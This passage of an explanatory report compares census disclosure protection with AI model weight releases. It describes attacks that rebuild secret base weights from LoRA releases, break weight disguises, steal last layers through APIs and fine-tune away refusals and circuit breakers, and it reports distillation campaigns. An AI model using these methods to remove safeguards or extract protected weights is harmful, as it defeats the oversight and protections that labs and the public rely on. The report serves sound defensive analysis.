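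The two decisions also differed in procedure. Before settling on the 2020 system, the Bureau released five rounds of test files and changed its settings after complaints. The 2026 order took effect the day it was issued, without public comment. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls this way of overriding a statistical agency's expertise unprecedented, as far as its authors know. 404 Media's *The Trump Administration's New Census Data Rules Are a Policy Disaster* reports that the administration made the rule in private and without expert input, while the Census Bureau says it gave the department technical guidance. Both accounts could be true if the department consulted only its own staff. The public has no test results showing how much the order would reduce the data's usefulness or how well coarsening would protect people.

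The department can't override Title 13, and the order includes a clause stating that it doesn't conflict with any law. If coarsening can't make a table safe, the Bureau still has to withhold it, and employees who disclose someone's answers still risk prison. But the order directs the heads of both agencies to work with the department's lawyers on a separate legal evaluation of every product before release, which gives the lawyers more influence over what counts as a disclosure. Eichamer's remark about noise that the law didn't require suggests the department thinks the Bureau had been reading its duties too broadly.

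The Supreme Court has read them broadly too. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), it refused to let two local governments see the Bureau's address lists and held that Congress had meant to prevent any disclosure of raw census data, not only of data with names attached. That case concerned the Bureau's own files. Neither the Alabama suit nor the America First Legal suit resolved whether the same protection covers records that an outsider could rebuild from lawful tables.

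A later administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the next presidential term begins in January 2029, about 15 months before census day. By then the Bureau will have published its demonstration file, collected comments and planned its tests around coarsening. It would have to return to noise late in the schedule and with a smaller staff. According to Michigan Public, federal job cuts had already reduced the Bureau's staff before the order.

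## Can an unreleased base model's weights be rebuilt from models derived from it?

An attacker can compute a secret base model's weights almost exactly if a lab makes several models from it by low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) and publishes the complete weights of each. Researchers have done this with as few as five releases. No one has demonstrated such an attack on fully fine-tuned or distilled models.

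### Three versions of a small matrix

Suppose a lab's secret base model has a single weight matrix with the rows (4, 2, 7), (1, 5, 3) and (8, 0, 6). The lab publishes three versions, each with 9 added to a different entry on the diagonal. An attacker knows that each version differs from the base in at most one entry, but not which entry or by how much.

| Entry | Secret base | Version A | Version B | Version C |
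|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Centre | 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Bottom right | 6 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| The other six | As above | Same | Same | Same |

With only A and B, the attacker sees that they differ at the top left and in the centre. The base can't be either model, because the other would then differ from it in two places. So the base has either 4 and 5 in those places, which is correct, or 13 and 14, which would mean A changed the centre and B changed the top left.

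Version C rules out the second candidate, because it has 4 and 5 in those positions and could have changed only one of them. Every entry is now unchanged in at least two of the three versions, so the attacker can take a majority vote on each. The tract table similarly reduced solution variability to zero for the block with two girls. An extra release can remove candidates but never add them, as long as the attacker is right about how the lab made the releases.

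Real fine-tuning changes far more than one entry, so an attacker needs a looser assumption. With LoRA, the attacker can assume that each change has low rank. A rank-one change can alter every entry of a matrix, but all the rows of the change must be multiples of a single row. If the attacker assumes only that each change has rank one, infinitely many base matrices are consistent with A and B. For example, fine-tuning might have altered the whole top row in A and the whole middle column in B. If the entry where that row and column cross changed by the same amount in both, A and B would agree on it, but the base could have had any number there.

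With version C, the true base is still the only candidate left. Subtracting B from A cancels the base and leaves the difference between their changes. That difference involves only the first two rows and columns, so A's change must lie within them. Subtracting C from A shows that A's change must also lie within the first and third rows and columns, so A can have changed only the top-left entry. The same argument works for larger matrices and higher ranks if the three changes don't overlap in this sense, so three releases can in principle be enough to rebuild the base.

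### Guessing the base and the changes in turn

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, turned this idea into a practical attack, which they call Spectral DeTuning. The attacker has n complete models and assumes that each released matrix W′ᵢ is the sum of a shared base matrix W and a change Mᵢ whose rank is at most r. The lab has merged each change into the weights, so the attacker never sees it separately. The goal is to choose W and all the changes so as to minimise

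Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with every Mᵢ of rank r or less.

The attacker looks for one shared matrix and n low-rank corrections that together reproduce the releases with the smallest squared error. Each matrix in the model is a separate problem, so many computers can share the work. The attacker doesn't need training data or have to run the model.

Finding W and the changes all at once is difficult, but each half of the problem is easy if the other half is solved. Someone who knew the base could subtract it from each release to get the changes. Someone who knew the changes could subtract them and average what was left to get the base. The attack starts with a guess and alternates:

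1. Average the releases to get a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each release and keep only the r strongest components of the result, as an estimate of that release's change. (A standard method called singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one components in order of strength.)
3. Subtract each estimated change from its release, average the results to get a better guess at the base, and return to step 2.

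In the small example, the first average has 7, 8 and 9 on the diagonal instead of 4, 5 and 6. Subtracting it from A leaves 6 at the top left and −3 in the other two diagonal places. The strongest component is the 6, so the attacker subtracts 6 from A's top-left entry, reducing it from 13 to 7. B and C have 4 there, so the new average for that entry is 5. The error has fallen from 3 to 1, and each further round divides it by three.

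The alternation works because averaging dilutes every change. When the guess is subtracted from a release, that release's own change remains large, while the other changes leave small traces, most of which step 2 discards. Neither step can increase the total squared error, but the method can still get stuck on a wrong answer that neither step improves. With only A and B, the first guess is 4.5 too high in two places, and subtracting it from A leaves 4.5 and −4.5. These are the same size, so the attacker has no reason to keep the right one.

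Horwitz and colleagues found that the method was slow and inaccurate at high ranks, so they started with only the strongest components and added more whenever progress stalled. In an attack on the image generator Stable Diffusion, this raised the share of layers with a mean squared error below about 10⁻¹⁶ from under 40 per cent to over 95 per cent.

An attacker can work out the rank of each release's change by comparing every pair of releases. The rank of the difference between two releases can't exceed the sum of their changes' ranks, and the full set of pairs gives enough of these limits to determine each rank. This method gave the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations the team tried. The same comparison reveals a release from a different parent, because its difference from the others has full rank. When the team added a model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set derived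 from version 1.5, it was easy to detect.

### How close the copies came

The team attacked three public models, which let them check the results against the real weights. They had 15 fine-tuned versions for each experiment and repeated each experiment ten times with different random selections. The table shows how much a weight in the original model typically differs from the same weight in a fine-tuned release or in the recovered copy.

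| Original model | Releases used | Difference, one release | Difference, recovered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 0.0003 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B, a language model, fine-tuned on example conversations | 12 | 0.00005 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B, with further training on people's preferences | 8 | 0.00001 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

These averages give little weight to the few layers that the method recovers badly, so behaviour is a useful second test. For Stable Diffusion, the team generated pictures from 100 captions and scored how different they looked from the original model's, with zero meaning identical. The fine-tuned releases scored 0.51, and the recovered model scored 0.009. The recovered Mistral models gave answers much closer in meaning to the original's than the fine-tuned ones did, although this varied a lot depending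 on which releases were used. The prompts were ordinary, so the experiment didn't directly test whether dangerous abilities came back, but a copy this close should have whatever abilities the original had.

The Stable Diffusion test is the most realistic because the team hadn't trained the releases it used. They downloaded them from Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, and the releases had been fine-tuned for styles such as pastry and lava. The team trained the Mistral releases itself, on random samples of the same data. The attack also takes little computing power, since a cluster of desktop graphics cards can recover Mistral's base weights in under five minutes.

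Three releases are enough in principle, but the attack needs five to twelve in practice, probably because real changes overlap and the alternation can stall. Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer. Higher ranks make the attack harder. In one set of tests on ViT with a fixed number of releases, the copy was nearly perfect at rank 8, but at rank 32 it was hardly closer to the original than an ordinary fine-tuned release.

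A real attacker couldn't compare the result with the secret base, but could measure how badly it fits the releases. In a Stable Diffusion attack, this error followed the true error almost perfectly. But a good fit doesn't prove that there are enough releases to identify the base. In the small example, the wrong base with 13 and 14 fits A and B perfectly. For the census, solution variability limited how wrong a reconstruction that fit the published data could be, but Horwitz and colleagues calculated no such bound for models.

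### Where the method stops working

The attack recovers the most recent model that all the releases were built from, which may not be the one the lab wants to hide. Suppose a lab trains its base to refuse dangerous requests and then makes five LoRA versions of the safer model. Each release is the safer model plus a low-rank change, so the attack finds the safer model and the original base stays hidden. The attacker gets the original only if the lab applied the safety training separately to each release, as Horwitz and colleagues did with Mistral.

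The attack assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights by a matrix of limited rank, and full fine-tuning removes that limit. If a change can have any rank, every possible base fits the released models perfectly, because the attacker can attribute any difference between the base and a release to fine-tuning. The attacker would need to find some other pattern in the changes. Horwitz and colleagues call full fine-tuning the most general case and probably the hardest.

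Models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from scores, may have such a pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after this kind of training, in which they included preference training. Although the developers had left every weight free to change, between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed effectively the same. The changes weren't low-rank, so Spectral DeTuning wouldn't work on them. In the four models for which the team reports ranks, the average rank of the changes was more than 99 per cent of the maximum.

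However, changes to a small share of the weights resemble the first version of the small example, where the attacker could take a vote. If three releases each changed a random 20 per cent of the weights, about 90 per cent of the weights would be unchanged in at least two releases, and a vote would restore them. Mukherjee and colleagues were studying training and didn't try this. Their results suggest it would be harder in practice, because different runs often change the same weights, and a vote can't restore a weight that every release has changed. Two runs that differed only in their random seeds each changed about 37 per cent of the weights, and each run changed about 60 per cent of the weights that the other did.

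A mostly correct copy might also not be good enough. The Mistral releases were already within 0.00005 of the original on a typical weight and still behaved differently from it. Labs usually train a model on example answers before they use reinforcement learning, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that this stage left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged. If all the releases shared that stage, even a perfect vote would recover only the model that stage produced.

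Horwitz and colleagues also report no test on rounded releases. The base weights they recovered are so accurate that the releases they attacked probably stored more digits than the 16-bit formats in common use. In one such format, bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, which is more than fine-tuning moved a typical weight in the Mistral models. Such rounding could hide much of the low-rank pattern. Nobody has an equivalent of Dinur and Nissim's theorem for fine-tuned models, which would show whether the base could still be rebuilt from enough rounded releases.

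### Does any commercial family qualify?

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no commercial model family that met their conditions. Labs were publishing models in several versions, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, and LoRA was becoming popular, but the team knew of no developer that had used LoRA to align several versions of one base. It is still unclear whether any commercial family meets the conditions. Meta's distilled models don't, and Muse Spark Open is only a single release. If a lab has published two or more models of the same shape, an outsider can subtract one model's weights from another's and check whether the difference has low rank.

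Suitable groups of models are common outside the labs. *One Offset, Many Models* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) studied 31 fine-tuned models from 26 groups, including both low-rank and full fine-tunes. All were built on three bases, with 13 on one base. These bases are public, so there is nothing to recover. But if a lab shared a secret base with a dozen business partners and let each publish a merged LoRA version, the partners could jointly expose the base even if none of them was careless.

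### Attempts at a defence

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but suggested that a lab might train its models so that the attack would need an impractical number of releases. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach for models that run on customers' phones. They remove the strongest few components from each weight matrix of the base and hide them in the LoRA changes, which they encrypt with keys held in a secure part of the phone. The base is useless without those components, so Stable Diffusion's pictures collapse and GPT-2 repeats itself.

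Ahn and colleagues ran Spectral DeTuning on the protected files, and the recovered weights stayed far from the originals however many sets of LoRA changes the attacker had. Hiding a random component instead didn't protect the weights. They claim only that their scheme resists known attacks, and they exclude theft of the keys. That exclusion matters because a customer's phone combines the pieces into the base plus an ordinary low-rank change. Someone who could read the combined matrices for several tasks could run Spectral DeTuning on them. The scheme also doesn't suit open releases, since anyone who downloads an open model is meant to have its working weights.

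Another approach is to disguise the weights each time the device uses them. The secure part of a phone or laptop is too slow to run a language model, so some systems send the heavy multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip, where the device's owner can observe them. These systems first mask each weight matrix by reordering or rescaling its columns, or by adding a sparse or low-rank matrix, and they change the masks regularly to stop an attacker from accumulating information. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the owner can record several masked copies, line up their columns and combine them to work out the low-rank mask. Each change of mask therefore gives the owner another copy to compare. A little further training then produces a model that performs about as well as the hidden one.

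This is the reverse of the secret-base problem: the hidden model is the fine-tuned one, and the attacker already has its public parent. In both cases, a low-rank disguise protects a matrix poorly if an attacker can see the same matrix under several different disguises. Zhou and colleagues also designed stronger masks, against which the attacker did only about as well as someone who could only query the model. They tested these masks only against their existing attack, so an attack designed for the new masks might do better.

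A lab could also try to scramble each open release so that its matrices no longer line up with those of the others, without changing what the model does. Some developers already do this to stop people merging their models. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) describes an attack that largely undoes the scrambling. After the attack, merged models performed up to 97 per cent as well as merges of unprotected models. The attack exploits the fact that a fine-tuned model's weights are still mostly its parent's. It was designed to make merging possible, not to recover a secret base, but it is a reason to doubt that scrambling would protect a secret base for long.

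### Security as a game

All of these defences rely on tests against particular attacks, as census swapping did. Cryptographers prefer to define security as a game between a defender and any possible attacker, and Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, did this for methods that publish model weights in a disguised form. They describe three games:

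- In the weight-recovery game, the developer trains a model and publishes a disguised version. The attacker sees only that version and wins by producing weights sufficiently close to the originals.
- The efficient-inference game is for schemes that deliberately make the public version slow. The attacker wins by getting the same answers with less computation than the public version needs.
- In the indistinguishability game, the attacker is given two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data, and a disguised version of one of them. The attacker wins by telling which one it came from.

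A scheme is secure in the first game if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning, and in the third if no attacker does noticeably better than guessing. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a scheme secure in either the second or the third game is also secure in the first. This is because an attacker who can recover the weights can win the second game by running the fast original model, and the third by comparing the recovered weights with the two candidates.

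Security in the first game is therefore the weakest of the three guarantees. Failing it shows that a scheme is broken, but a scheme can pass it and still let an attacker copy the model's abilities by distillation.

Yang and colleagues mention, but don't analyse, a stronger version of each game in which the attacker can request several releases. This is closer to the situation of a lab that releases a family of models, although the lab also changes the model's behaviour between releases instead of just disguising the same weights again. Zhou and colleagues include the number of copies the attacker sees in their definition, but their attacker wins by matching the hidden model's accuracy, even if the weights differ. Neither definition comes with a rule, like composition in differential privacy, for working out how much each further release adds to the risk.

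### Ten minutes to undo TaylorMLP

Yang and colleagues tested their definitions on TaylorMLP, a scheme published in 2024 that lets people run a model on their own computers, up to eight times more slowly than normal, without seeing some of its weights. A language model has blocks in which it adds a secret number b to each input, applies a known curve f and multiplies the result by a secret weight w. TaylorMLP publishes neither w nor b. It chooses a reference input z₀ and publishes the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates the curve near that point using its slope, its curvature and so on. The first two coefficients after the constant are

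Θ₁ = w × f′(z₀ + b) and Θ₂ = w × f″(z₀ + b) / 2.

Neither coefficient alone reveals w, but twice the second divided by the first is f″(z₀ + b) / f′(z₀ + b), which doesn't contain w as a separate factor. Since the curve is public, the attacker can usually solve this for z₀ + b with a standard numerical method, then divide Θ₁ by f′(z₀ + b) to get w. Subtracting z₀, which is also public, gives b. This is the same as the four employers' problem, except that both numbers come from a single release.

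The attack recovered between 99.76 and 100 per cent of the weights that TaylorMLP had processed in six models, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1 per cent of the true value. The largest model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and renting a similar computer for that long would have cost about 22 cents. The few failures came from numerical errors in the division. The experiment doesn't show that every disguise will fail, but TaylorMLP was introduced with tests of its accuracy and speed and no proof that it was secure.

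### Extraction through an interface

Attackers have also recovered a small part of some models that labs hadn't released. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) recounts how Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that this could be done through an ordinary API. A language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If there are 4,000 internal numbers and 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores from enough answers can count those ways, which gives the model's width, and can then work out the last layer up to a change of coordinates.

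This method doesn't reach the dozens of other layers in a large model. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) is a theoretical study of when someone could learn the weights of attention layers, another main component of language models, from a model's outputs alone. It covers a simplified case with no immediate practical use. The same kind of analysis can reveal when a lab has updated a hosted model, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on such services. These results matter less for a lab with a release family, because an attacker can learn far more by comparing complete weights than from outputs alone.

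### Which releases give the base away?

If a lab quantises, prunes or merges its base model directly, the published results can expose the base without any sophisticated attack. Two copies pruned in different places could each supply weights missing from the other. If the lab averages its base with a public model in equal parts, anyone can double the published weights and subtract the public ones to get the base. If the lab keeps the proportions secret, an attacker could try many values and see which gives a working model.

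| What the lab releases | Can an outsider compute the base's weights? |
|---|---|
| Several merged LoRA versions of the base | Yes, with 5 to 12 releases in tests |
| One merged LoRA version | Not from that release alone, because many bases fit |
| Several full fine-tunes | No demonstrated method |
| A quantised copy of the base | Yes, to within the rounding |
| A pruned copy without retraining | Yes, for the weights that remain |
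| The base averaged with a public model | Yes, if the outsider can find the proportions |
| A distilled model | No demonstrated method |

Many real releases combine several of these steps, such as a full fine-tune that the lab then prunes or quantises. Researchers have largely not examined attacks on such combinations, so these releases may not be safe. Distillation gives the strongest reason for confidence, because a student with a different shape has no matrices to line up with its teacher's. The case for full fine-tuning is weaker because it rests on the lack of a known attack, and a lab can't withdraw released weights if someone later finds one.

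## Can the dangerous capability return without the base weights?

A dangerous capability can return even if nobody recovers the base model's weights. Someone who wants the capability only needs a model that has it, which can be smaller than the base model or have a different design. An outsider might train the capability into a released model, or train another model on the base model's answers. Comparing two versions of a model can also reveal what a lab added or removed. Because a capability can return in part, researchers usually measure it with test scores.

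### Training a released model further

A lab can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model usually keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and others that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. More training can remove the wrapper. Several teams designed safeguards to resist this, but attackers could undo them within a few hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples.

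Before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much danger further training could add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few real attackers could match.

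They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

In biology, they trained gpt-oss on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It beat the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, the level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio,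 it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model.

The hacking results were weaker. Training the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. Neither the model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field.

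This is good evidence about gpt-oss but weak evidence about stronger open models. If poor time management held gpt-oss back, a model that manages its time well might gain much more from the same training. Wallace and colleagues also had fairly little training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. They warned that even small open models might reach High if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

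### Leaving the knowledge out

If training can undo a refusal, a lab could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving the data from several biology collections. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had received the full amount. After both were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well in biology.

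The two models differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled test. But the result is plausible, because a training set with half as many biology papers will still contain most of the same facts.

O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, ran a much cleaner experiment. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design and the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens, but filtered the text for some of them. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats, about 8 per cent of the total. For the last stage of training, a gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

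The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

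The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models stayed resistant for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that labs apply after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. It quickly stopped working even when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

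| | Refusal training | Circuit breaking | Filtering before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab changes | How the model responds | How the model processes dangerous topics | What the model has read |
| Further training on harmless text | Can weaken it | Quickly defeats it | No effect in tests |
| Further training on dangerous text | Defeats it | Defeats it far sooner than filtering | Resisted for 10,000 steps |
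| Giving the model a document with the answer | No protection once refusals are gone | Blocks the answer, unless the attacker also retrains the model | No protection |

The last row shows filtering's main weakness. The filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the team gave them one, so a web browser could make up for much of what filtering removed. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained a model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This argument is less convincing for a capable model, which might explain how to apply the information as well as repeat it.

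They also admit that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get, because the harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were also small and weak by commercial standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a plan.

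Filtering also comes too late for a lab that already has a dangerous base model, because every fine-tuned, pruned or quantised version starts from weights trained on the dangerous material. The lab would have to train a new model from scratch, or distil the base model into an untrained student model using only harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues cite promising work on distillation by Lee and others in 2025, but those students had at most 500 million parameters and were tested against at most 500 steps of retraining.

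Neither team measured whether several related releases are more dangerous than the most capable one alone. An attacker with several related models could at least choose the one that is easiest to retrain. Wallace and colleagues also mention that an attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies this danger. With several models, an attacker could send each part to whichever one handles it best.

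Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases in capability can add up over successive releases. OpenAI gave particular weight to how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do, and judged the addition small. But if ten releases in a row each raise the best public score by two points, the score rises by 20 points in total, even though no single increase looks large. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model's absolute ability as well.

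### Learning from a closed model's answers

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so a copier can use it on a closed model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the copier can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the result also depends on how many answers the copier can get and how much computing power the copier has for training.

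AI companies reported extensive unauthorised copying of their models in 2026. OpenAI told Congress in February that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was using disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences, Taipei Times (2026) reported. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

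By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives recent counts for five of them.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
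| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These figures measure how much the labs collected but don't show how much their models improved. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train three generations of its Qwen models, but doesn't estimate how good those models would have been without it. Anthropic found in its research that distillation could produce large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because the model had learned general reasoning that applies to both.

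That second finding suggests that blocking questions about a dangerous skill may not be enough to withhold it. But Anthropic published no experimental design or scores to support the finding. The company also has an interest in it, since it sells the model that the labs were copying and argues that the copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The finding doesn't contradict the filtering experiment, because O'Brien's team tested whether models knew particular facts, while Anthropic is describing better reasoning. A student model might gain the reasoning from its teacher and find the facts elsewhere.

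Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies usually show users only a summary of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment that trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. Summaries therefore make copying less effective, but the experiment doesn't show that they prevent it.

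The companies' defences have improved quickly. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Even a 99 per cent cut would leave a campaign of Alibaba's size with about 1.5 million exchanges. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning, arguing that customers need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

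None of this protects an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can generate as many answers as they like and has no account for the lab to close. A base model that the lab never lets outsiders use is much safer from copying, because outsiders can collect answers only from the models derived from it.

Companies' reports show two ways a copier can benefit from having several models to choose from. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then switched to another American lab's best model and to Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used the other lab's model to solve hacking problems and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its solutions. Strong safeguards on a lab's newest model may therefore achieve little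 if an older model has enough of the same ability.

Copiers can also follow a lab from one release to the next. When Anthropic launched a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But neither case shows that a student taught by several related models becomes more capable than one taught only by the best of them, and the companies have published no such comparison.

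### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up traits that don't appear in its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a student on the numbers alone. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats.

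Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any given input, the teacher's output will differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects the output. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

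Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. A small enough step therefore brings the student closer to the teacher or leaves it where it is, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs is no longer JΔ, so the argument fails.

Models in a release family often share their starting weights, so this result applies to them more than to most pairs of models. Suppose a lab fine-tunes one copy of its base model on dangerous material and keeps it private, then uses that copy to write harmless training data for a public model built from the same base. Checking the data for dangerous content might not catch everything that passes from the private model to the public one.

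It is less clear how much could pass this way. A fondness for cats is much simpler to transfer than the skill to design a weapon, and the mathematics guarantees only a small movement in the teacher's direction. The effect may also be less general than it first seemed. The 2026 paper argues that it is a by-product of low-rank fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

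### Comparing two versions

Someone who has two versions of a model can subtract one from the other, much as the readers of salary tables did. For example, a very simple model might consist of one number, the average salary of ten people, which is $60,000. One person asks the owner to delete their data, and the average for the other nine is $58,000. The ten salaries add up to $600,000 and the nine to $522,000, so the person who left earns $78,000. The deletion was meant to protect that person's record, but it exposed the record to anyone who had both averages. Either average alone would have revealed very little about them.

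Bertran, Tang and colleagues showed in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) that this also works almost perfectly on linear regression, a standard method that predicts a result from a weighted sum of someone's characteristics. They extended the attack to some more complicated models, testing it on tables of personal data and on images. Isolating one deleted document from a large language model would be far harder, because the model has billions of weights and learns from a vast amount of text.

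Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, asked what data a lab had added to a language model, rather than what it had deleted. They compared the model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searched a large public collection of text for the documents that best accounted for the change. They didn't need any of the real training data to do this. To check the result, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the documents they had found.

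| Task | Random documents | Documents chosen by comparing weights | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles by topic (accuracy, higher is better) | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| Predicting text after training on web documents (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Choosing documents this way closed about two thirds of the gap in the first task and three quarters in the second. The chosen documents have a similar effect on the model to those the lab used, but they may not be the same documents. That would be of little use to someone trying to expose private records, but it could be enough for someone trying to reproduce an ability. The result may also weaken O'Brien's hope that attackers would struggle to find good training data. However, neither of Morris's tasks involved dangerous knowledge, and the method can only find documents that are already public.

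Comparing versions of a model is less useful for recovering a dangerous ability than for recovering a secret record. If a lab publishes a model, discovers that it has a dangerous skill and replaces it with a version that lacks the skill, anyone who kept the first version can still use the skill without comparing anything. They would mainly learn from the second version what the lab was worried about. The comparison could matter more if the lab later made the same deletion in a much stronger model. An attacker might then compare the older pair to work out what the deletion changed and try to reverse it in the new model. No single release would create that risk. Morris and colleagues didn't test this attack.

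Unlike retraining and distillation, this route always requires at least two versions. Keeping the base secret gives some protection, because Morris and colleagues' method starts from the original weights, and subtracting one sibling from another leaves a mixture of two sets of changes. But if the siblings are merged low-rank versions, an attacker may be able to recover the base first and then examine each set of changes separately. The extra releases would then reveal something about how the lab trained every member of the family. Morris and colleagues' results don't show how much each further version would add.

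## Which census practices could a lab use when it releases a family of models?

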